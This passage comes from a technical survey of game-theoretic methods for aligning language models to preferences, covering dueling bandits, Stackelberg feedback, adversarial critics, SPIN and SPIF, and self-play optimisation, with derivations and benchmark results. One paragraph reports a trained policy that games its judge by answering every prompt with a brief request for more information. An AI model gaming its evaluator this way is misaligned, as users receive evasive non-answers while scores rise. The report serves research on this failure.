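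It is also unclear who benefits from a lottery. It may suit questions of opinion, where Liu and colleagues are most concerned about a single answer crowding out the rest. On a question of fact, a cycle in people's preferences does not justify giving a wrong answer some of the time. A user who asks once also gets only one response, which may be the one they like least.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness in pairwise comparisons and fairness between groups as separate problems. The two-player game addresses robustness. For fairness, the paper surveys methods that give each group its own utility and maximise some measure of overall welfare, and notes that the results depend strongly on the measure. Asking groups what they want also gives them a reason to misreport it, so some researchers model the groups themselves as players.

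The preference game cannot do this, because a preference function records what share of people prefer one response to another but not who they are. In the example of Munos and colleagues, a policy that knew each user's type could give $y_2$ to type 1, $y_1$ to type 2 and $y_3$ to type 3. Every user would then get a response they like at least as much as either alternative, without a lottery. *To Go Far, Go Together* takes a similar approach, fitting a reward model to each user.

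## Training two learners against each other

The minimax winner is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent, so the most direct way to find it is to train the opponent as well. One learner is trained to raise an objective and the other to lower it. The choice of adversary determines what the trained policy is robust to. In the preference game, the adversary is a rival policy. Researchers have also used an editor that rewrites the first learner's answers, a reward model that lowers the policy's score wherever the data allow, and a rule that counts only the policy's worst results.

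### Policy against policy

Yue, Broder and colleagues (2012) introduced the simplest version in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. In each round, a learner picks two of $K$ options and finds out only which one won. A search engine can do this by mixing the results of two ranking methods and recording which method's links people click. Regret measures how likely the best option would have been to beat the two the learner chose. Their algorithm's expected regret grows as $(K/\epsilon)\log T$ over $T$ rounds, where $\epsilon$ is how far above 50% the best option's win rate is against the runner-up. The result assumes the options have a consistent order from best to worst, which rules out cycles.

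Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped this assumption in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. Their learner sees a context, such as a search query, and chooses among policies that map contexts to actions. When preferences form cycles, there may be no policy that beats all the others, so they look for a von Neumann winner, the minimax winner within the class of policies. Their first algorithm runs two copies of a bandit learner. Each copy sees the context, picks an action and receives a payoff that depends on whose action wins. Because both copies have low regret, their average policies approach a von Neumann winner.

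Regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT\log N}$ with $N$ policies, but the algorithm has to store a weight for each one. With 3 actions and 10 contexts there are 59,049 policies, and with 100 contexts there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$. The regret bound is only about three times as large with 100 contexts, but storing the weights would be impossible. Two other algorithms replace the list of weights with a routine for solving classification problems over the policies. Their time and memory grow only with $\log N$, though their regret guarantees are weaker.

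Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, extended the approach to decisions over many steps. They combined the two episodes that a rater would compare into a factored Markov game, whose state has two halves, one per player. Each player's actions affect only that player's half, and the payoff comes at the end, from the comparison of the two trajectories. Each player's policy may depend only on its own half, because the trained policy will have no opponent when people use it. An equilibrium under this restriction is a von Neumann winner, so an algorithm that finds such equilibria can learn from general preferences. If raters judge only the final state, each player can instead use an algorithm designed for rewards that change between episodes. For preferences over whole trajectories, the guarantees cover the number of episodes but not the computing time.

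For language models, the game between two policies usually includes a penalty for each player:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[P(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

Training against a rival protects the policy from being beaten by any other policy, at least according to the judge, but only if the rival also learns. Cai and colleagues contrast the game with IPO, which trains a policy to win against a fixed opponent and so gives no guarantee against stronger ones. In the earlier example with answers X, Y and Z, the best reply to an even mixture is to always answer Y, which loses to X 60% of the time.

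Training two policies against each other is called dueling. It requires keeping two large networks in memory. Each policy also faces an opponent that keeps changing, which can make their strategies cycle instead of converging.

### A leader and a follower

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, make the players take turns. A leader $\pi$ answers the prompt. A follower $\omega$ then sees both the prompt and the answer, and writes a reply that it tries to make raters prefer. Leaving out the KL penalties, the objective is

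$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \omega(\cdot \mid x,y)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

The name refers to Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a market in which one firm commits to a decision before its rival. Usually in such games, the follower is given only the leader's probabilities. Here it receives the leader's actual answer, so its best reply to that answer doesn't depend on how often the leader gives it. The follower's learning problem therefore stays fixed while the leader changes.

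With a penalty of strength $\beta_F$, the follower's best strategy is to sample a reply $y'$ with probability proportional to $\omega_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x,y)\exp\big(P(y' \succ y \mid x)/\beta_F\big)$. The leader then has an ordinary RLHF problem, in which it maximises a score: how often an answer still wins after the follower has tried to improve on it. Pásztor and colleagues prove that the game has a unique solution when both penalties are positive.

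Without penalties, an answer's score is its worst win rate against any other answer, and the leader gives the answer with the highest score. Voting theorists call this the Simpson-Kramer rule. If one answer beats all the others, the leader and the minimax winner both give it. They differ when preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75%, and C beats A 60%. The minimax winner gives A half the time, B 20% and C 30%. The leader always gives A, whose worst win rate is 40%, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C. Pásztor and colleagues see always giving the same answer as an advantage in applications that need consistency.

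However, the leader can choose an answer that loses to every other. This happens if the three groups are equally common and 49% of each group rank a fourth answer, D, first while 51% rank it last. A, B and C each win only 33% of the time against one of the others, while D wins 49% of the time against each of them. The leader maximises its worst win rate, so it always gives D, even though a majority prefers any of the other three, while the minimax winner never does.

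The follower can also revise answers after training. Pásztor and colleagues consider a user who asks for new answers until one suits them. When preferences among answers A, B and C form an even cycle, the minimax winner gives each answer a third of the time. A user who wants A then gets it within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70% of the time. The follower answers A with C, C with B, and B with A, so the user gets A within two tries 67% of the time and always within three.

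Most of this advantage comes from not repeating answers, since drawing from the minimax winner without repeats would give the same figures. The follower also helps only if the user's favourite answer is part of the cycle. If 60% of people prefer A to B and there are no other answers, the leader gives A. The follower then does best by repeating A, because A ties and B would lose. The 40% who prefer B never get it, however often they ask.

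Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) had already proposed nearly the same game in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*. One policy writes an answer, a second improves it, and the first learns to write answers that leave the second as little as possible to improve. They wanted the method to be robust to changes in the data, so its solution depends on people's preferences and the reference policy, but not on which policy produced the training comparisons. They also convert the game into a single loss for a fixed dataset, so it can be solved without adversarial training.

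Pásztor and colleagues train both players together by gradient steps, with larger steps for the follower so that it can keep up with the leader. They prove that the average of the policies comes within $\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but they do not prove this for the final policy. The proof also assumes that the algorithm adjusts the probability of each answer directly. With a neural network, the objective no longer has the shape the proof requires.

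In practice, one network serves as both leader and follower, which saves the memory a second network would need. The leader receives only the prompt, while the follower also receives the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it.

The main experiments use HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Pásztor and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to each attribute and used the five models as voters. Among 20 answers to the same prompt, the votes contained a cycle for 57% of prompts. This is weak evidence about people's preferences, because there were only five models, with accuracies from 59% to 78%.

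They compared their method with Nash-MD, an algorithm from Munos and colleagues for the game with simultaneous moves. The same five-model judge supplied the training signal and the final win rates:

| Starting model | Leader against Nash-MD | Follower against Nash-MD | Follower against leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% |

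With the smallest model, the leader ties with Nash-MD and the follower is clearly better. With the two larger models, the leader is clearly worse than Nash-MD, and the follower only ties with it, using two rounds of writing where Nash-MD uses one. Pásztor and colleagues note that the 3B leader was still improving when training stopped, and that giving the follower less weight might help the leader.

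The evidence that the follower learns to revise is stronger. With the smallest model, the judge preferred the follower's revisions to the starting model's answers 80% of the time and to Nash-MD's answers 60% of the time. When Nash-MD was instructed to improve its own answers in the same way, the judge preferred the new version only 49% of the time. Training a model to revise therefore helped where the instruction alone did not. Further revisions added little. The system's average win rate against the starting model, with both allowed the same number of tries, was 74% with one try, 77% with two and 76% with five.

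The researchers also used a 70-billion-parameter judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that others had fine-tuned on demonstrations. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 8.8% before this training. Afterwards, the leader reached 35.0% and the follower 44.6%, compared with 33.4% for a version that the model's developers had trained with DPO. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the follower's score fell from 67.5% to 61.9%, while the leader's rose to 71.7%. The DPO version scored 75.2%.

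Training against a strong opponent does not correct for a bad judge. In one run with the 1.5B model, where both players had equal weight, the leader beat the starting model 85% of the time by replying to every prompt with a short request for more information. The five-model judge favours brief, simple answers. Since the follower's payoff came from the same judge, the follower had no incentive to expose the problem.

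### Adversaries that target the judge

Another approach makes the judge the adversary. Several of these methods keep a reward model, so they still assume that each response has a score. They instead address the problem that a policy can find responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, train the reward model and the policy in turn. Leaving out the penalty on the policy, the objective is

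$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{gold}}}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{gold}}$ is a source of good answers and $\mathcal{R}$ contains the reward models that still predict the human comparisons well. The reward model tries to score the policy's answers below the good ones. If the policy has learned to pad its answers because length raises the score, the reward model can respond by giving length less credit. Cai and colleagues describe the purpose as correcting the mismatch between a policy that changes during training and preference data that do not. This protection depends on having good answers for comparison, and it can penalise the policy for differing from them even when its own answers are better.

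Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) designed *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* for a fixed dataset with no new comparisons. In a simplified form, their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where the critic $r$ again has to fit the comparisons. Here the adversary guards against overconfidence about answers that the data do not cover. Suppose two reward models fit the data equally well, but one gives a rare answer a score of 3 and the other gives it −1. An ordinary pipeline might happen to fit the first and train the policy to give that answer. The critic uses the second, so the policy gets credit only for improvements that every plausible reward model supports. The cost is caution, because the policy will also avoid rare answers that really are better.

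The adversary can also choose the data, drawing from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of preference distributions close to the observed one. The objective is then $\max_{\pi}\min_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, Q)$, where $J$ measures how well the policy does under $Q$. This protects against noisy labels and differences between the people who gave feedback and those who will use the system. Chu and colleagues (2025) use a game of this kind, which Pásztor and colleagues describe as the policy playing against an adversarial distribution of preferences. Cai and colleagues report that the game's guarantees hold when the shift in the data is bounded. They also describe a game in which an attacker writes prompts that expose a model's weaknesses and the defender learns to handle them. This protects against harmful requests missing from the original prompts.

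**Risk-sensitive games.** Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, keep the preference game but change how each player values an uncertain result. Suppose one answer wins 60% of the time against each of the opponent's answers, while another always wins against half of them and wins 20% of the time against the rest. An ordinary player considers only the average win rate, which is 60% for both. A player that averages only over the half of the opponent's answers it does worst against values the first at 60% and the second at 20%.

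This amounts to a max-min problem with a restricted adversary. Averaging over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of an opponent's answers gives the same value as letting an adversary reweight them, as long as no answer becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\min_{q \,\le\, \pi'/\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{y'' \sim q}\big[P(y \succ y'')\big]\Big].$$

The adversary does not need a second network, because its best reweighting puts all the weight on the worst part of the sample. At $\alpha = 1$ the adversary cannot change the weights, so the game is the ordinary one. Horwitz and colleagues treat this measure as one of a wider family called convex risk measures.

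The game is no longer zero-sum, because both players can be pessimistic about the same comparison. If each has an even chance of winning, both may value the game as a loss. Even so, Horwitz and colleagues prove that one policy playing itself is enough to find the equilibrium, provided that both players use the same risk measure and there is a KL penalty. This works because adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the risk-adjusted value, so both players rank the available answers the same way. Players with different risk measures would need separate policies.

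More risk aversion requires a stronger penalty. The training algorithm converges to the equilibrium at a geometric rate if the penalty strength $\beta$ is greater than $2\bar\lambda$, where $\bar\lambda$ measures how much the risk adjustment distorts the game. Estimates of a risk-adjusted value from a few answers can also be biased. With $m$ samples the bias is proportional to $1/m$, and longer training does not remove it. Horwitz and colleagues add a second learner that estimates this bias and subtracts it. They call the two learners a leader and a follower, but the follower is not an adversary. In a small simulated game with 15 samples per step, the correction reduced the remaining squared error by a factor of about 50.

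For language models, Horwitz and colleagues report better safety results with no statistically significant fall in the overall win rate. Their motivation is the harm that chatbots have done to a small share of vulnerable users. However, the main theory applies the risk adjustment only to the opponent's answers, so an answer that half the population loves and half hates still counts as a 50% win rate. Protecting the unhappy half requires a separate adjustment across groups of annotators. Their full loss allows this, but it needs data on who preferred what.

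### The adversary hidden in SPIN

SPIN trains a language model to favour demonstrations over its own earlier responses. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training involves an adversary that is not apparent, defined by the model's own probabilities.

Their starting point is adversarial imitation learning, which researchers developed largely for robots that learn from expert demonstrations. A reward player looks for a function that scores the demonstrations above the learner's behaviour, while the policy tries to score well on that function:

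$$\max_{r}\,\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{data}}}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \psi(r).$$

The regulariser $\psi$ penalises extreme rewards. The adversary protects against superficial imitation because it can choose a reward that detects any consistent difference between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrations. No reward can distinguish the two once their distributions match.

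In practice the players take turns. In round $k$, the reward player finds a reward $r_k$ that separates the demonstrations from the responses of the current policy $\pi_k$. The policy then maximises $r_k$ with a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_k$, which gives $\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_k \exp(r_k/\beta)$. As in the derivation of DPO, one can solve this equation for the reward:

$$r_k(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

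Putting this expression into the reward player's objective leaves only the policy to train. With a logistic loss the result is SPIN, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{data}},\; y' \sim \pi_k}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_k(y' \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

A single network therefore does the work of both players, and the log-ratio between its new and old probabilities is the reward.

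Nothing in SPIN limits how large this reward can get. With unlimited data, the best reward for the logistic loss is $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{data}}/\pi_k)$, up to a constant. This reward grows without limit as the model's probability of giving a response approaches zero. For a response that makes up 30% of the demonstrations, the reward is 2.3 if the model gives it 3% of the time and 4.6 if the model gives it 0.3% of the time. Real datasets make this worse because they usually contain one demonstration per prompt, which the model is unlikely to reproduce word for word. A flexible network can then separate the demonstrations from the model's responses perfectly and keep lowering its loss by making the rewards more extreme, even when the demonstrations are no better than the model's responses.

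A version of SPIN with a linear loss has the same weakness. SPIN does not limit the size of the reward, but even with a limit $R$, the best reward would be $+R$ for every response that is more common in the data than in the model's output and $-R$ for every response that is less common, regardless of the size of the difference.

Li and colleagues instead penalise the squared reward on both sets of responses:

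$$\psi(r) = \frac{c}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}}\big[r^2\big] + \frac{c}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r^2\big].$$

For each response, the reward player now maximises $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}\big(r - \tfrac{c}{2}r^2\big) - \pi\big(r + \tfrac{c}{2}r^2\big)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r^{*} = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{data}} - \pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}} + \pi},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. With $c = 2$, the rewards in the example become 0.41 and 0.49, and no reward can exceed 0.5. The policy then minimises a form of the chi-squared divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that stays bounded here because the comparison is with an equal mixture of the data and the policy.

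Li and colleagues call the resulting method SPIF. It replaces SPIN's logistic loss with a squared one that moves the log-ratio reward towards $1/c$ on demonstrations and $-1/c$ on the model's own responses. A further term limits the change from one round to the next. A bounded reward still allows large changes in the policy. In their experiments $\beta$ is 0.001, so a reward of 0.5 corresponds to a log-ratio of 500. For a response of 256 tokens, that would make each token about seven times as likely on average.

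SPPO learns from a preference model instead of demonstrations, but Li and colleagues show that it fits the same framework. They replace the demonstrations with the policy's own responses, each weighted by its probability of winning against the policy's other responses, and replace the model's output with the same responses weighted by their probability of losing. With the squared penalty, the reward player's objective becomes SPPO's squared loss. The best reward is proportional to how far a response's win rate is from 50%, so it is bounded. The reward has no bound in SPIN or in iterative DPO, which repeats the DPO update on new comparisons.

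The term "adversarial" fits SPPO only loosely. In SPIN, the reward player is trained to distinguish the model's responses from the demonstrations, and the differences it learns change as the model improves. In SPPO, the hidden reward only fits win rates supplied by the preference model, so the algorithm does not search for flaws in the policy beyond those the preference model already detects.

The theoretical case uses the duality gap, the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to a best reply. It is zero at an equilibrium. If rewards stay between $-R$ and $R$, Li and colleagues show that after $K$ rounds the average policy and average reward have a gap of at most order $R^2/\sqrt{K}$. Halving $R$ therefore cuts the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given accuracy by a factor of 16.

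This does not prove that SPIN converges more slowly. In the same paper, Li and colleagues show that each exact SPIN update with $\beta \ge 1$ reduces the KL divergence between the data and the model to at most $1 - 1/\beta$ times its previous value. This geometric rate is much faster than $1/\sqrt{K}$, and it holds even though the reward is unbounded. At $\beta = 1$, a single exact update would match the data. The argument for bounding the reward therefore depends on what happens with finite data and imperfect optimisation, which has to be tested experimentally.

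In the experiments, SPIN's gradients began near $10^4$ and then fell to about $10^{-4}$. This is what one would expect from a logistic loss after the network has separated the two sets, because the loss is then almost flat. SPIF's gradients mostly stayed between 10 and 100. Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 examples from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and tested them on ARC-Challenge, MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Averaging the four scores after three rounds gives:

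| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIF has the highest average score for all three models, but it beats SPIN by only 1.9 points on the smaller Qwen model and 0.7 on the larger one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 88.6% with SPIF and 86.3% with SPIN. SPIN does about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. These tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so they do not show whether people would prefer the answers.

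Changing $c$ gives more direct evidence that the size of the reward matters. Performance fell when Li and colleagues lowered $c$ from 2 to 0.5, which allows rewards four times as large. It also fell when they raised $c$ to 8, probably because the targets for demonstrations and model responses were too close together to tell the two apart.

SPIF's average score on Qwen3-4B stopped improving after the third of six rounds. Li and colleagues expected this, since a method that imitates a dataset has nothing left to learn once its responses match the data. SPPO is limited by its preference model, because the policy can improve only as long as that model can distinguish better responses from worse ones.

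## Training one policy against itself

Dueling trains two policies against each other, but both players in the preference game have the same options and the same goal, so the second policy may be redundant. A single policy could supply both responses in every comparison.

The idea comes from work on bandits. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2014) introduced Sparring, in which two copies of a bandit algorithm compete, as in the later algorithm of Dudík and colleagues. Sparring did very well in experiments, but its inventors could not prove a bound that explained these results. *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) replaced the two copies with one. Its algorithm, SelfSparring, counts each option's wins and losses and uses the counts to draw all the options for the next comparison. The paper proves that regret grows as $(K/\Delta)\ln T$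 for $K$ options, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best two. The proof assumes that the options have a consistent order from best to worst, which rules out cycles. It also assumes that if one option beats another, it does better than that option, by a proportional amount, against anything weaker than both.

SPO, the algorithm from Swamy and colleagues, needs neither assumption. They prove that one learner is enough for any preference function, whichever no-regret algorithm it uses.

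### Why one learner is enough

The average margins between each pair of policies in a finite list form a matrix $M$. If the players mix these policies with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the first player's payoff is $p^{\top} M q$. Antisymmetry means that $M^{\top} = -M$.

The first step is to show that some minimax winner is an equilibrium strategy for both players at once. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees an equilibrium $(\hat p, \hat q)$, though the two strategies may differ. Neither player can gain by switching, so for all $p$ and $q$,

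$$p^{\top} M \hat q \;\le\; \hat p^{\top} M \hat q \;\le\; \hat p^{\top} M q.$$

Each of these expressions is a single number and equals its own transpose. By antisymmetry, $p^{\top} M \hat q = \hat q^{\top} M^{\top} p = -\hat q^{\top} M p$, and the same goes for the other two. Substituting and multiplying by −1 reverses the inequalities:

$$q^{\top} M \hat p \;\le\; \hat q^{\top} M \hat p \;\le\; \hat q^{\top} M p.$$

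This is the condition for an equilibrium in which the first player uses $\hat q$ and the second uses $\hat p$. In a zero-sum game, combining the first player's strategy from one equilibrium with the second player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. So $(\hat p, \hat p)$ is an equilibrium, and both players can use the same policy.

The next step is to show that self-play finds such a policy. Imagine two learners that run the same no-regret algorithm from the same starting point. In round $t$ they hold $p_t$ and $q_t$. The first learner's payoff for a policy $\pi$ is $M(\pi, q_t)$, and the second learner's is $-M(p_t, \pi)$. If $p_t = q_t$, antisymmetry gives

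$$-M(p_t, \pi) = M(\pi, p_t) = M(\pi, q_t),$$

so both learners see the same payoff for every policy. They make the same update and are still identical in the next round. By induction they never differ, and one can delete the second learner without changing anything. If the algorithm uses random numbers, the imaginary pair has to share them.

What remains is to bound the error. Write $\bar p$ for the average of $p_1, \dots, p_T$. The learner's regret is

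$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \max_{p} \sum_{t=1}^{T} M(p, p_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} M(p_t, p_t) = T \max_{p} M(p, \bar p).$$

The second sum is zero because a policy ties with itself. The first sum simplifies because a rival's total margin over all rounds is $T$ times its margin against the average policy. The strongest rival therefore beats $\bar p$ by a margin of exactly $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. By antisymmetry, either player could gain this much by switching from $\bar p$ to that rival. The duality gap is the sum of the two gains, $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$, which is the bound Swamy and colleagues state.

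With three options and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's average regret is at most about 0.04, so the average policy wins at least 48% of the time against any rival. This is because a policy that could beat the average policy would have earned a positive total payoff over the rounds, and a no-regret learner would have shifted towards it.

Two no-regret learners approach an equilibrium in any zero-sum game. Antisymmetry only makes it possible to use one learner instead of two.

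Real judges can violate antisymmetry. If a language model favours whichever response comes first, $M(y,y')$ and $M(y',y)$ no longer sum to zero, and a response may be preferred to an identical copy. Querying the judge on each pair in both orders and using $\tfrac12\big[M(y,y') - M(y',y)\big]$ as the payoff guarantees antisymmetry.

The guarantee covers the average policy rather than the last one. Using the average means saving the policy from every round, picking one at random and following it for a whole trajectory.

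### A reward that moves with the policy

From the learner's side, self-play looks like ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward that keeps changing. In round $t$, the reward for a trajectory $\xi$ is its average margin against the current policy's own trajectories:

$$r_t(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi' \sim \pi_t}\big[M(\xi, \xi')\big].$$

This is the trajectory's win rate, rescaled so that 50% becomes zero. For a language model, the exact version of SPO uses this margin as the payoff in the Hedge update. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* starts from the same update but uses the win probability instead of the margin, which only halves the effective step size.

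In the earlier example with answers X, Y and Z, a policy that starts from an even mixture first shifts towards Y, whose reward is 0.1. If it reaches 80% Y, with 10% each for X and Z, the reward for Y falls to 0.03 and the reward for X rises to 0.13, so the next update favours X. If the policy is already at the minimax winner, the update leaves it unchanged.

Swamy and colleagues compare this to a curriculum in which the standard rises as the learner improves. The policy's average reward against itself is $M(\pi_t, \pi_t) = 0$ in every round, whether its outputs are poor or excellent, so measuring progress requires a separate test.

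The moving reward also makes SPO more like reward modelling than its name suggests. A reward model fitted to fresh comparisons between the current policy's outputs approximates how well each output does against that policy. Swamy and colleagues point out that reward-based training or DPO might therefore reach a minimax winner on average if the scores are refitted often enough to new comparisons. Their three-response counterexample assumes fixed scores.

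### Faster convergence when there is a clear winner

Average regret usually shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate for a finite list of policies $\Pi$ in which one policy, $\pi^*$, beats every other by a margin of more than $\Delta$, while the others beat each other by no more than $\Delta$. With Hedge as the learner, the error after $T$ rounds is at most

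$$\frac{1 + 2|\Pi| \ln T}{\Delta T}.$$

To see why, let $s$ be the probability that the learner currently gives $\pi^*$. The payoff of $\pi^*$ is at least $(1-s)\Delta$, because it ties with itself and beats everything else. Any other policy loses to $\pi^*$ by at least $\Delta$ and gains at most $\Delta$ from the rest, so its payoff is at most $-s\Delta + (1-s)\Delta$. The lead of $\pi^*$ is therefore at least $s\Delta$ in every round. Since all policies start with equal probability and $\pi^*$ always leads, $s$ never falls below $1/|\Pi|$. Under Hedge, the probability of every other policy therefore decays exponentially, and the total regret grows only with $\ln T$.

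With three policies, $\Delta = 0.5$ and a million rounds, a rival can beat the average policy by at most 0.00017 under the fast bound, compared with 0.0042 under the general bound. This advantage disappears when there are many policies, because the fast bound grows with $|\Pi|$ and the general one only with $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|}$. For 1,000 policies, the fast bound becomes smaller than the general one only after about 45 million rounds. The fast bound is probably pessimistic, since the proof uses the starting share of $\pi^*$ even after that share has grown.

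These conditions can fail even when preferences come from a reward function. Suppose four responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The best beats the second by a margin of 0.46, but the second beats the last by 0.76, so no value of $\Delta$ satisfies both requirements. Hedge would still converge quickly here, because the best response's margin against every opponent is at least 0.14 higher than any other response's.

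The conditions matter more when the overall winner wins narrowly and the other responses form a strong cycle. Suppose one response beats each of three others 51% of the time, and each of those three beats the next in a cycle 75% of the time. Whenever the policy favours one member of the cycle, the member that beats it has a payoff (win rate minus loss rate) close to 0.5, while the overall winner's payoff is close to 0.02. The learner then keeps moving around the cycle, even though the solution is to always give the overall winner.

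### Learning from one comparison per round

The result so far assumes that the learner receives every policy's payoff in every round, but human raters may provide only one comparison. Swamy and colleagues extend the result to this case with importance weighting, a standard technique.

In each round, the algorithm draws two policies, $\pi_t$ and $\pi_t'$, from its current distribution $p_t$ and observes only the margin $m$ between them. It estimates the payoff of $\pi_t$ as $m/p_t(\pi_t)$ and the payoff of every other policy as zero. If a policy has a 10% chance of being drawn and wins outright ($m = 1$), its estimate is 10. The estimate is far too high in that round and zero in most others, but its average is correct. Antisymmetry gives a second estimate from the same comparison, since the payoff of $\pi_t'$ is $-m$. The algorithm can average the two estimates with any fixed weights. It must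 also sometimes draw policies uniformly at random, so that no policy drops out of the comparisons.

The average policy still approaches a minimax winner at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, but the estimates are noisy and the error depends much more on the number of policies. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of about $\sqrt{n/T}$ for $n$ options per player, and notes that no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case. When the learner sees every payoff, the error scales as $\sqrt{\log n / T}$ instead. For 1,000 options, ignoring constants, learning from single comparisons takes about 145 times as many rounds to reach the same error as learning from every payoff.

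Ito and colleagues also show that a clear winner helps with this limited feedback. They use two learners, one for each player, and both run Tsallis-INF, an algorithm that does well against fixed payoffs and against an opponent that adapts. When one option beats all the others, regret grows in proportion to $\log T$ times the sum of $1/\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the winner's margin over option $i$. The bound doesn't depend on the margins among the losing options, so it covers the narrow winner above a strong cycle. However, each option that the winner beats by only 0.02 adds 50 to the sum.

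### The practical algorithm

A simulated robot has too many possible trajectories to list, and nobody can calculate an exact win rate against the current policy. The practical version of SPO estimates it from a queue of recent trajectories:

1. Fill a queue with $B$ trajectories from the starting policy.
2. Sample a new trajectory from the current policy.
3. Compare it with every trajectory in the queue, and use the average margin as its reward.
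4. Pass the trajectory and its reward to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which updates the policy.
5. Add the trajectory to the queue, drop the oldest one, and return to step 2.

Swamy and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for problems with a few discrete actions and soft actor-critic (SAC) for robots with continuous movements. Both are standard algorithms that, like Hedge, raise the probability of better actions by a limited amount at each update. Neither needs to be changed, because SPO only replaces the reward. Since most such algorithms use a reward at every step, SPO spreads each trajectory's reward evenly over its steps.

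The queue held 1,000 trajectories in the three-option experiments and either 10 or 100 in the robot experiments. A longer queue gives a more precise win rate. For a trajectory that wins half the time, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 comparisons, 5 with 100 and 1.6 with 1,000. But a longer queue also contains older trajectories, so the reward measures success against earlier and usually weaker policies.

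The same problem affects SAC's replay buffer, which stores past experience for reuse in training. The stored rewards go out of date as the policy changes. A reward model can rescore old trajectories with little compute, but SPO would need new comparisons. Swamy and colleagues therefore cut the buffer from a million entries to 100,000 when they used the queue of 100.

The practical algorithm returns the single policy that does best on validation data, while the theoretical version returns the average of all policies. Choosing one policy requires a way to rank them, and the theorem doesn't apply to a policy chosen this way.

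Human raters cannot judge each trajectory as it arrives, so Swamy and colleagues suggest holding the policy fixed while raters judge a batch. The guarantee still holds if batches stay smaller than about $\sqrt{T}$. Batching interrupts training less often, but raters still have to judge as many pairs.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) addresses a different problem, the effort of watching whole trajectories. It also has no reward model, but raters compare short segments, which need not begin in the same situation. Several raters judge each pair, and the method converts the share of votes into an estimated difference in reward by inverting the logistic function. This brings back the assumption that a reward explains the preferences, so the method can't handle cyclic preferences as SPO can.

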